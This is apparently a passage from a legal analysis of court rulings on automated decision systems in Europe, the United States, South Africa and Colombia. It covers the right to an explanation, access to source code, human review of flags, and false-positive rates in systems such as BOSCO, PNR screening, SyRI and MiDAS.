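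The ruling gives CK less than the Vienna court had hoped. That court had asked whether the information must allow her to verify that it was true, but the ruling addressed whether she could understand it. A clear explanation can still be wrong, and common techniques for explaining a complex model make this more likely because they only approximate its behaviour near a single case. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Mike cites, considers such explanations inadequate for high-stakes decisions and would use models that people can understand from the outset. The requirement to describe the principles "actually applied" seems to rule out an approximation that misdescribes them, but CK could hardly detect one by herself. Verification is left mainly to the authority or the court, which seems reasonable provided that the judges have expert help, as they did in Vienna.

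The judgment also interprets the GDPR, which the EU legislature can amend, so its legal basis is narrower than the phrase "right to an explanation" suggests. If the legislature removed the provision, Article 47 and the principles of good administration would still require a public authority to give reasons, but it is much less clear that they would require anything of a credit agency. According to Mike's summary of a survey by Metikoš and Ausloos, national courts have also disagreed about whether the GDPR's duty to explain covers decisions in which a person took some part.

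### The source code of an electricity subsidy

An explanation that suits a refused customer may be of little use to someone looking for a fault in the program. Spain's Supreme Court faced this problem in a case about BOSCO, a government program that determines who qualifies as a vulnerable consumer for a discount on electricity bills. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025) describes how the program works. The electricity company enters details of the applicant and her household, and BOSCO returns a result that she meets the requirements, that she does not, or that the check is impossible. The company has to follow the result. If the applicant is found ineligible, neither she nor the company learns why.

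In September 2018, Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the government for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code. It reported that the program wrongly refused widows and asked large families for a consent that the law did not require. The national transparency council ordered the government to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls that protection an excuse for hiding how programs decide on people's rights.

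Two lower courts sided with the government. They reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure, and that an applicant could challenge the outcome by showing that she met the legal conditions. This is the payslip argument again, and it has some force, since a judge can establish income and family size without the software. The first court added that the specification and the test cases already showed how the program worked.

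The Tribunal Supremo rejected it in September 2025. A refusal without reasons makes it harder for the applicant to complain effectively and harder to find errors, which an automated system repeats for every similar applicant. Spanish law also requires reasons for automated administrative decisions, and in a program like BOSCO the reasons lie in the parameters that the code sets. A description of what the program is supposed to do was therefore not enough. Only the code would allow an exact check that the program followed the law.

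The judges found the arguments for secrecy weak. Intellectual property mainly protects an investment against competitors, but the state had written BOSCO to perform a public task. The state could also forbid Civio to publish the code or use it for other purposes. The security argument was more serious, because the program connects to databases that record, among other things, who has a disability or has suffered domestic violence. Government experts had testified that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe. The Tribunal Supremo accepted this as fact but replied that if a risk common to all programs were decisive, no one could ever get access to source code. Outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses early, and Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

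The two rulings can be reconciled because CK and Civio wanted to know different things. CK wanted to know why an operator had turned her down, and the Luxembourg judges thought an algorithm was the wrong thing to give a person. Civio wanted to know whether a program applied the law correctly to everyone, and the Spanish judges thought a description was too little. BOSCO was also unusually well suited to source code inspection because it translates legal conditions into instructions. The source code of a system that has learned from past cases might reveal little about its decisions, so an auditor would need the trained model, the data and a chance to run tests.

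BOSCO is weaker authority for a right to source code under Article 47 than it may seem. Civio was not a refused applicant, and it relied on the right of access to public information in Article 105 of the Spanish constitution. The Tribunal Supremo said expressly that this right is not fundamental, although it is closely connected to some fundamental rights, including the right to effective judicial protection. The court also gave weight to the absence of any independent authority that checks whether such programs work correctly. If Spain created such an authority with full access to the code, the government would have a better argument for keeping the code from everyone else.

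### Who has to do the work?

All of these entitlements depend on somebody using them. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 that the search for a right to an explanation risked a "transparency fallacy", which Mike describes as the appearance of a remedy without substantive protection. They worried that most people lack the time, money and expertise to ask for an explanation, understand it, spot what is wrong with it and then go to court. CK did all this. More than five years after she had won a final ruling, the Court of Justice told the Vienna court what that ruling meant, and the case still had to go back to Vienna. Few people would do the same for a phone contract, and fighting for a benefit may be hardest for the people who need it most.

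Others can act on people's behalf. The GDPR lets individuals authorise a non-profit to complain or sue for them, and member states may allow such organisations to act without being asked. Civio needed no applicant's permission to request the code, and whatever it finds could help every household that BOSCO has wrongly refused. But the case took seven years, and the judgment gave nobody a discount. Someone still has to use the code to find the errors and get the refusals reversed.

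Regulators can move faster and do not depend on a complainant who understands the system. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company. In 2022, as Mike reports, the Swedish authority fined Klarna Bank partly because its privacy notice listed the types of data behind its automated credit decisions without saying which circumstances always led to a refusal. The Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), responded to the ruling in CK's case by writing to the financial services trade body about people's right to information on credit scoring. Such a letter can improve the explanations thousands of customers receive without any of them having to sue. Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act add rights to complain to a regulator and to have some decisions explained. How much any of this achieves depends on the regulator's staff and its willingness to confront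 public bodies as well as companies.

The law can also respond to opacity by shifting the burden of proof to the operator. Mike points out that the *SCHUFA* judgment treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition with exceptions, so an operator must show that an exception applies even if nobody has objected. Equality law offers an older model. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish equal pay case, the Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand how their employer set wages, and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that it did not discriminate. Under a similar rule for automated decisions, an agency that could not explain a refusal would lose the case. This would give agencies a strong incentive to keep good records and choose intelligible systems, but it might also deter them from using more accurate systems that are hard to explain. People would also still have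 to bring the cases.

Edwards and Veale's objection therefore succeeds against explanation as the sole remedy. Mike also considers explanation insufficient without real human oversight and a right to challenge. The objection is much less persuasive when explanation is one part of a system that relies mainly on organisations, regulators and rules of proof. Even then, individual complainants cannot detect some errors, which appear only in statistics.

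### A judge afterwards, not an official beforehand

Article 47 guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, which in practice means human judges, but it does not determine who or what makes the first decision. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union required an explanation of the score but did not criticise the phone operator for using it to make the decision.

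The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention by the operator, but this right comes from the legislature and is not expressly guaranteed in every case. Article 22 guarantees it expressly when an automated decision is necessary for a contract or is based on the person's consent. When EU or national law authorises the decision, which is the usual route for public authorities, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. The preamble mentions human intervention for all cases, but it is not binding in the way the articles are.

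A judge often comes too late to prevent the harm, and in such cases the right to an effective remedy requires a delay before the decision takes effect. The asylum seeker in *Gebremedhin* was entitled to stay until someone had examined his claim, and a month's notice before HMRC stopped a payment would have worked in a similar way. Both measures can prevent harm without requiring a human to make the original decision.

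A better argument for involving an official at the start is that some systems produce results that nobody can reconstruct later. A court could not properly review such a result, so an authority bound by Article 47 could not keep using the system unchanged. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in its 2022 judgment on air passenger screening. The authority could have an official reach her own decision and record her reasons. It could also switch to a simpler model, or keep the data and program version behind each result so that an expert could repeat the calculation. The right to an effective remedy rules out the unreviewable system but does not require any particular one of these solutions.

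A Child Benefit system that suspended payments without any official being involved could therefore satisfy the right to an effective remedy if it gave parents notice, a clear reason and quick access to an independent body that could restore the money.

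## What did the EU's top court derive from the Charter for air passenger screening?

HMRC took its flags from airline passenger data, and special units across the EU screen similar data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this screening in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the strongest example of a court tying both human review and the monitoring of errors to fundamental rights. The judgment is usually called *Ligue des droits humains*, after the Belgian organisation that brought the case, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights lists it as *CJEU Case C-817/19*.

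When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) with the itinerary, means of payment, luggage and any special requests. The United States demanded these commercial files after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the EU adopted its PNR Directive in 2016, after the 2015 Paris attacks (Kuşkonmaz, 2023, *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*). Airlines must now send the records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a Passenger Information Unit in the member state concerned.

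The Ligue asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the law that put the directive into effect in Belgium. That court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive itself was compatible with the Charter, which applied because the directive is EU law. The Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only after reading many conditions into it.

### A hit and a second look

Software first compares each passenger's record with databases of wanted people and objects, and with "pre-determined criteria" that describe suspicious patterns. According to *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), such criteria can include a credit card that traffickers have used, an oddly inconvenient route or luggage that does not fit the trip. If the software finds a match, called a hit, an officer in the unit then reviews it and decides whether to pass it on to the police or another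 authority. In Baum and Laux's terms, the officer is a gate, because no hit is passed on without her approval.

The software wrongly flagged at least five out of every six people it identified in 2018 and 2019, according to a European Commission working document cited in paragraph 106 of the judgment. Officers reviewed the hits individually, so the figure measures the software against their judgment rather than against what the passengers were really doing. It also combines database hits with criteria hits and leaves out any offenders the software missed.

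Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, regards a very high rate of false positives as a mathematical near-certainty because serious offenders are so rare among passengers. If 1,000 of 100 million passengers were offenders, software that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand innocent passengers would flag 900 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the reported rate is better, one reason may be that it includes matches with people the police already want. The criteria, which look for people unknown to the police, may do worse on their own.

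The judges accepted that the many false positives limited the system's suitability, but they did not find it unsuitable, because the screening had already identified some passengers who presented a risk. They added in paragraph 124 that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people. Human review was therefore part of what made the screening lawful. However, this reasoning starts from the error rate, so it would be much less persuasive for software that was nearly always right.

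### What the units and the police must do

Under paragraph 179, the authorities may not base a decision that significantly affects a passenger solely on the automated result. The unit must review every hit before passing it on. It must hold the hit back if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory.

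Under paragraphs 205 and 206, member states must give officers clear and precise rules for reviewing each hit, and the units must set objective criteria for the review, so that officers in the same unit treat similar passengers alike. Paragraph 207 requires the units to document both the automated processing and the human review, so that others can check them later. The court also requires the units and their supervisors to have enough staff and equipment. Under paragraph 208, the authorities must, "where applicable", prefer the result of the human review to that of the software. Since a rejected hit should never leave the unit, this presumably matters most when an officer passes on a hit but doubts part of it.

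Thönnes complains that he could not find the objective review criteria in the judgment. This is slightly unfair, because reasonable suspicion gives officers a question to answer, though not a method for answering it from a booking. An officer can rule out a mistaken database hit by comparing the passenger's date of birth with the wanted person's. But when a passenger matches the criteria because of an odd route, the passenger really did take that route, and the record may contain nothing that explains why. HMRC's staff faced a similar problem when they had little to check the travel data against.

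The judges also required a form of performance monitoring. Under paragraph 201, the units must revise their criteria regularly and use their experience to reduce false positives as much as possible. A unit can hardly do this without recording how many hits each criterion produces and how many its officers reject. The court reasoned that fewer false positives help keep the intrusion into passengers' privacy to what is strictly necessary, so monitoring protects the right to privacy directly. However, as Thönnes and Vavoula point out in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), the judges never said how many false positives would make a system disproportionate.

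### What the passenger and the judge may know

Paragraph 210 requires the authorities to ensure that a passenger can understand how the criteria and the programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The same applies to the criteria that officers use in their review. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves before the passenger sues. If the passenger sues, paragraph 211 entitles the judge to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger may examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

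The Court of Justice took these rules from the Dutch visa case and *ZZ* (2013), neither of which involved software. *ZZ* concerned an EU citizen whom the United Kingdom had barred on security grounds. In Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), Brouwer welcomes the parallel, since a visa refusal based on a secret objection is also a kind of black box. But she doubts that it helps enough, because a traveller who cannot board a flight and does not know the criteria will struggle to judge whether a court would find those criteria discriminatory.

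### Which duties come from the Charter

How far the ruling applies beyond air passenger screening depends on whether each duty comes from the directive or the Charter. The judges did not always separate the two, so some of the classifications below are debatable.

| Duty | Paragraphs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No adverse decision by automation alone | 179 | The directive's wording, with the Charter's preamble in support |
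| No self-learning system that alters its criteria without human review | 194–195 | The directive's word "pre-determined", with Article 47 of the Charter as a further reason |
| Regular revision to reduce false positives | 201 | The directive's wording on revision, read in the Charter's light as to its purpose |
| Clear rules and objective criteria for human review | 205–206 | The directive read in the Charter's light |
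| Documentation of the screening and the review | 207 | The directive's wording |
| Priority for the human result | 208 | The court's interpretation of the directive's ban on solely automated decisions |
| An explanation that lets the person decide whether to sue | 210 | Case law on Article 47, applied through the directive's general right to go to court |
| Access for the court, and usually the person, to criteria and evidence | 211 | Case law on Article 47, applied in the same way |

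The court held that the directive, read with all these conditions, complied with the Charter, but it did not hold that the Charter would require each condition if the directive were silent. The EU legislature could therefore remove the main basis for paragraph 194 by deleting the word "pre-determined" from the directive. The duties in paragraphs 210 and 211 would remain, because they rest on a Charter right that already applied to people whom no computer had screened.

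Thönnes objects that much of this is not interpretation. He finds nothing in the directive about the duty in paragraph 210, which he reads as a duty to notify people. The court also cut the ordinary period for keeping the data to six months, although the directive sets it at five years. He thinks judges should strike down a law that lacks essential safeguards and let the legislature write a new one. He has a point about democratic legitimacy. But if the duty to explain is not in the directive, it must come from the Charter, so his criticism strengthens the constitutional reading of that part of the ruling.

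Two earlier rulings help show whether the Charter can require human review without a statute that mentions it. In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the Court of Justice blocked a planned agreement on sending passenger name record (PNR) data to Canada. It reasoned that automated analysis of unverified data always has some margin of error. It therefore required that the criteria be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and that each positive result be individually re-examined before any measure that harmed the passenger. However, the draft agreement already prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing, so the judges were again relying partly on a text other than the Charter.

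*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) is better evidence. It concerned a French law that required telecommunications companies to run automated analyses of their customers' traffic and location data to detect suspicious patterns. The EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications has no rule about human review of such analyses, but the court required a person to re-examine each positive result before any adverse measure was taken. It also required regular checks that the models were reliable and up to date. It derived both duties from a general clause on necessity and proportionality, read in the light of the Charter. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* (Kuşkonmaz, 2026) traces how the court carried its standards for the criteria from the Canadian case to the French one and then to *Ligue des droits humains*.

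All three cases concerned mass screening of people who were not suspected of anything, with serious consequences for anyone the software flagged. The requirement of human review should therefore extend to other systems of that kind. Thönnes and Vavoula apply the court's standards to the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), designed to screen visitors who do not need a visa, and to a proposal to search online communications for child sexual abuse material. A benefits agency bound by the Charter would also find it hard to argue that the ruling did not apply to it if six in ten of its flags were wrong and families lost their income as a result. The ruling gives much less support for requiring human review of an accurate system that issues parking permits. The judges also did not have to consider whether another safeguard, such as much better software, could serve the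 same purpose as human review.

### The dispute over self-learning systems

According to paragraph 194, the word "pre-determined" rules out "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change the assessment process, its criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". Paragraph 195 adds that the opacity of these systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. Officers could not then review the hit properly, and the passenger might lose the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees, including a real chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

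Commentators disagree about how much the ruling prohibits. In *Court ruling on passenger data*, published on the day of the ruling, Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, interpreted it as forbidding "black box" machine learning for rating passengers' risk. Kuşkonmaz's 2023 case note describes it as a de facto ban on machine learning insofar as the systems do not guarantee an effective remedy. Thönnes thinks it covers only systems that change their criteria without human involvement or are too opaque for anyone to challenge, and he warns that security agencies could avoid the ban by choosing "the right AI systems".

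The difference matters for a common design, in which engineers train a model on past cases, freeze it, and have an official approve every new version. Such a model has learned from data but does not change by itself, so paragraph 194 permits it on the narrow reading. That reading seems better, because if the judges had meant to exclude every system that learns from data, they would not have needed to mention the absence of human intervention or review. However, they used "machine learning" as another name for what they were excluding, which favours the broad reading.

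The frozen model may still be unlawful. If nobody can establish why it flagged a passenger, it raises the problem in paragraph 195, even though an official approved it. A program that rewrote its own rules every night would breach paragraph 194, even if the rules were short and easy to understand. Paragraph 195 applies more widely, since opacity can defeat a remedy whatever word the legislature has used for the criteria.

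In 2022, Thönnes expected that software might one day give satisfactory reasons for its recommendations. Software can now write a fluent explanation for almost any result, but a clear explanation can still be wrong, as CK's case showed. Kuşkonmaz adds that computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by transparency. A technique that helps engineers partly understand a model may not give a passenger grounds for an appeal. The judges were concerned with whether the authority could answer for its decision.

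The authorities may also deny that the rule concerns them. Kuşkonmaz reports that when the researchers Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska asked EU bodies about the risk indicators in ETIAS, only the border agency Frontex replied, and it said the system was not artificial intelligence. An outsider cannot tell whether Frontex is right without technical details.

### Did the judges take discrimination seriously enough?

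The directive forbids criteria based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health. The Court of Justice held that this also covers indirect discrimination, so a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The units may consider how people behave when preparing for and taking a flight. The criteria must include facts that reduce suspicion of a passenger as well as facts that raise it.

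*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* argues that the judges still overlooked important risks. Passengers enter much of the data themselves, and airlines care more about moving people efficiently than about accurate records, so some records contain gaps or made-up names and passport numbers. The screening has also produced few confirmed results for developing reliable criteria, so units may rely on their officers' experience, including any prejudices. Names, addresses and travel dates can indirectly reveal ethnic origin or religion, but removing them would make the records useless. The article also criticises the court for leaving the units to work out how to prevent indirect discrimination.

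The directive's privacy rules add to the difficulty. A unit may not process data that reveal a passenger's religion, so it cannot directly check whether a criterion about travel dates singles out people who fly home for a religious festival.

Human review may not solve the problem either. Thönnes and Vavoula cite research suggesting that people are more inclined to follow a machine's advice when it matches their own stereotypes. An officer prejudiced against a group might then reject false hits on other passengers but confirm those on members of that group. The judges also wanted units to use "experience acquired" when they revise their criteria, but according to Brouwer, that experience may reflect the officers' own bias.

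In the judges' defence, a constitutional court had asked them about the validity of a law, and they had no individual passenger's hit to examine. A challenge to a particular criterion, with evidence of whom it had flagged, would allow a much closer examination, but the challenger would first have to find out that the criterion existed.

### What followed

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the directive's survival regrettable in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022). Governments worried about the ruling that member states could no longer screen all flights within the EU unless they faced a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. The court put this limit in the headline of its press release, *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022).

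Most of the official debate that Kuşkonmaz describes was about flights within the EU. France suggested that the units could collect all the records and process only those from selected flights. Germany replied that collecting all the records would itself mean processing everyone's data indiscriminately. Belgium favoured new EU legislation, and some governments wanted to amend the directive. The European Commission's 2022 proposal on using passengers' identity data against crime adopted the court's selective approach to internal flights, and the EU enacted a regulation on the subject in December 2024.

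The rules on human review attracted less attention. Kuşkonmaz's 2026 article notes that governments are reluctant to share their risk assessments with one another, for administrative and national security reasons. This makes it harder to compare how units select passengers and check the hits.

The ruling remains relevant despite the EU's AI Act. In *Posts by Evelien Brouwer*, Brouwer argued in December 2024 that the act protects migrants too little because it contains blanket exceptions and leaves authorities wide discretion, so the general rules on fundamental rights remain important. For border screening, the duties the court drew from Article 47 may matter most where the act does not apply.

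## What have other courts required when automated systems were challenged?

In the air passenger case, the Court of Justice was interpreting a directive that already prohibited decisions based only on automation. Most courts elsewhere have had only a general right to apply, such as privacy, social security or fair procedure, so their judgments are better evidence of what such a right requires on its own. Claimants have won several of these cases, but rarely because a machine had made the decision.

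### A human check that nobody outside could see

The Dutch government used a system called Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for benefit and tax fraud. Groups of agencies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the social affairs ministry to link their records, usually on the residents of one neighbourhood. The records could come from 17 categories, including work, tax and housing. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and selected everyone whose total reached a fixed threshold. One warning sign was a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then checked the selected cases for false positives. The ministry issued a risk report on each remaining case, which it could keep for two years without telling the person concerned.

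Civil liberties groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. Dutch judges may not test acts of parliament against the Dutch constitution, so the claimants relied on European law. The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), held that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention. The judges accepted that the state had a pressing need to fight fraud, and they did not require it to prove beforehand that SyRI worked. They objected that nobody could verify the system. The state kept the risk model secret so that people would not adapt their behaviour to it. It assured the judges that SyRI used only a simple decision tree, but gave them no way to check this. The judges could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, and they could not tell whether SyRI, which the government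 had used only in "problem districts", singled out people who were poor or had an immigrant background.

SyRI therefore already had the kind of human check that many advocates of oversight demand. The court held that this was not enough, because the analysts made the final selection by a method as secret as the model. The law failed because it did not provide insight into the model "or at least" other legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy, which left the legislature some choice about how to fix it. The judges did not specify those safeguards, but they criticised the lack of any independent review before a project began. Each agency decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and the group that advised the minister was made up of bodies with an interest in catching fraudsters. A law that kept the model secret but gave an independent body full access to it might have survived.

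The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court did not decide whether risk reports were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, or whether the law also violated the rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy. It refused to order the state to disclose the risk models it had used. Because it was a court of first instance, its reasoning binds no other court, and the government did not appeal.

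### Powers that the law left too wide

A German court found a similar fault in two police laws in 2023. The police in Hesse used a platform called hessenDATA thousands of times a year to link previously separate databases. Hamburg had a nearly identical law but had not yet used it. The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which the same court had created in the census case.

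The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the more deeply the software intrudes on people's privacy, the stronger the grounds the police need before they may use it. The intrusion is graver if the software draws on more data, reveals more about a person, is more likely to err or discriminate, or makes links that are harder to retrace. Both laws allowed unlimited data and almost any method, including self-learning systems. The police therefore needed an "identifiable danger" to life, limb, liberty or something of similar weight, but the laws let them act on much less.

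A legislature can either demand stronger grounds or restrict the data and methods until weaker grounds suffice. If the software only speeds up searches that officers could realistically have done by hand, the ordinary rules on reusing data may be enough. Under this approach, a high error rate makes the software harder to justify, but it doesn't by itself oblige the police to have a person check each result.

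The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the Hamburg provision and left the one in Hesse in force, under interim conditions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest. One condition was that each use be accompanied by a written explanation of why the legal requirements were met. This makes a responsible officer justify each search before it is run, but does not require anyone to review what the software finds. The court added that the interim conditions did not bind the legislature. It rejected the rest of the complaints, and Hamburg had to repay only two-thirds of the complainants' expenses.

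In both countries the judges examined what the law allowed, regardless of how the authorities used it. The Hague court accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but faulted the law for leaving room for it. The German judges thought it irrelevant that nobody yet had the technology for unlimited analysis. A government therefore cannot make a broad power lawful by promising to use it with restraint. The drawback is that such judgments contain little evidence about how often a system is wrong.

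In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights examined how the police had treated one man, Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. The police identified him from photographs and a video on social media and arrested him on the underground days later. The judges inferred that the police had used facial recognition, since the government offered no other explanation for how they had found him so quickly. The court found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression and awarded him €9,800. It held that states using facial recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially when it is used live. An English court had already objected in *Bridges* (2020) that the rules on police facial recognition left officers too much discretion.

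Glukhin complained that the state had used an intrusive power against a peaceful protester under rules that hardly limited it. Human review would not have helped him, because the software had correctly identified him as the man in the photographs.

The European Court of Human Rights has not gone much further. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the court's registry, notes that the court has had few cases on AI. The paper highlights a principle from *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about stored fingerprints and DNA profiles. Under this principle, a state that claims a pioneer role in a new technology bears a "special responsibility" for balancing its benefits against private life. The Hague court applied the principle to SyRI although the Netherlands had not claimed to be a pioneer. The principle calls for close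 scrutiny without specifying which safeguards courts should require.

### Bad records and no way to correct them

The people who brought a case in South Africa could point to money they had lost. The country's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people aged 18 to 59 with almost no income. Since 2022 they have had to apply online. Software compares their details with government databases and checks with their banks how much money they received. If they receive more than R624 in a month, the system refuses the grant, even if the money is a loan or belongs to someone else. Refused applicants could appeal, but could not submit new evidence.

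Two organisations challenged the regulations, mainly under the constitutional rights to social security and equality. The High Court judge Twala (2025) declared both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The databases were out of date, and the government knew it. The government could not expect destitute applicants to keep its records accurate. The claimants cited a 2021 report that suggested the scheme wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Twala also concluded that the government kept using flawed checks to save money.

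The order lets people apply in person at the agency's offices and submit new evidence on appeal. It does not require a human to decide either the application or the appeal, so it leaves room for automated decisions. Twala calls the bank check "fully automated" in the sentence that condemns it, but a clerk who added up an applicant's deposits without asking what they were for would have wronged her in the same way, and software that let her explain a deposit might have avoided the problem. Twala was also wary of officials, and objected that the regulations gave them "unfettered discretion" to resolve conflicts between the two checks. That objection is a little puzzling, since the regulations provided that the bank data should prevail. The legal scholar Gaffley likewise thinks that automated vetting is not inherently unlawful, but that the state should monitor it.

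Dignity mattered most in the ruling on a more ordinary failure, which was that between 10% and 15% of approved applicants did not receive their money each month. Twala quoted an earlier judgment that treating people with dignity requires the state to act reasonably towards those who claim social security, and gave the agency four months to produce a plan. The claimants lost on one point, so the government may still ask applicants how they support themselves and how much money they received in the past month.

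The effect of the automated checks is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350.

The ruling may not last. allAfrica reported that Twala gave the government permission to appeal because the case was so complex and serious, and an appeal ordinarily suspends the order. The National Treasury had argued that no other method could establish so many applicants' means as reliably as the bank check, and that without it the state would in effect be paying everyone who applied. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government put the cost of the High Court's order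 at up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other assistance were enough for people without phones or digital skills. The claimants replied that the databases were wrong in 33% of cases and that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026).

American courts approach such cases through due process. The US constitution forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without it, and "property" can include a benefit or a secure job. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things when they decide how much procedure is due:

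1. what the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

George Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing before the government stopped his disability benefit. He lost in the US Supreme Court because the justices considered written medical evidence fairly reliable and he could get a full hearing and back pay later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped basic welfare payments, since the recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited.

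Under the *Mathews* test, a system's error rate is part of the constitutional question. Courts also weigh whether a safeguard, such as a human check, would prevent enough mistakes to justify the burden of providing it. A claimant can therefore win a human check, but only by showing that it would prevent mistakes.

Michigan's unemployment agency provided an extreme example of the second factor. From 2013 to 2015, its MiDAS system searched for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud, with penalties of up to four times the sum in dispute. The state then seized wages and tax refunds. A first review looked at about 22,000 findings that the system had made alone, and 93% were wrong. In a larger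 review of about 40,000 such findings, 85% were wrong. Even where staff had taken some part, 44% of the findings were wrong.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed claimants to pursue a due process claim against agency officials. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state itself for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. The state later settled for $20 million. The claimants mainly complained that the agency had taken their money without proper notice or a chance to respond. The agency could have addressed much of this complaint by making sure its notices reached people and requiring someone to consider their replies.

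Houston's school district rated teachers by a score that a private company calculated from their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those who scored badly. The company treated its formula as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that correcting one teacher's score would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. A hearing before a school official gives a teacher little protection if neither of them can check the score.

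The Houston judge said that if a public body bases such decisions on a secret algorithm, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy without making the company reveal its formula. This answers the common objection that transparency would destroy a company's property, since the company can keep its trade secret and the authority has to find another way to decide. The teachers lost their other constitutional arguments. The judge thought it rational enough to use test results to rate teachers, even if the scores were a blunt tool. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify.

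### Where a person has to decide

Houston's school district lost over the secrecy of its system, but a similar objection failed for Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin sentencing case. Prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. When sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge mentioned his high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose developer would not disclose how it weighed its factors. Loomis argued that he could not test the score, that it described groups rather than him as an individual, and that it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the judge had sufficient reasons for the sentence without it.

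That last reason explains most of the difference from Houston, where a teacher could lose her job because of the score alone. It is also where *Loomis* comes closest to requiring a human decision. A sentencing judge may consider the score but may not let it determine the sentence, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also include written warnings, for example that studies have questioned whether such tools rate minority offenders too harshly. These protections are weaker than they look, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased does not learn how much to discount it, and a judge who has been influenced by a score can usually find other reasons afterwards.

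Colombia's Constitutional Court was more explicit in its judgment T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had ruled for an autistic child in a dispute with a health insurer over the costs of treatment, and quoted ChatGPT's answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had already reached and justified his decision when he consulted ChatGPT. But it held that AI may not replace a judge in interpreting the facts, weighing the evidence or deciding the case. It also told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines. The distinction between consulting AI after reaching a decision and letting it replace the judge is sound in principle but hard to enforce, since often only the judge knows whether the decision was made before the chatbot was consulted.

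For ordinary administration, France's Constitutional Council accepted the opposite. In 2018 parliament relaxed the old French rule and allowed authorities to take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that officials would be giving up their power of judgment. The Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, relying on a set of safeguards:

- The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain its main features.
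- An authority that cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret may not decide by algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.
- People can ask the authority to reconsider, and it may not then rely on the algorithm alone.
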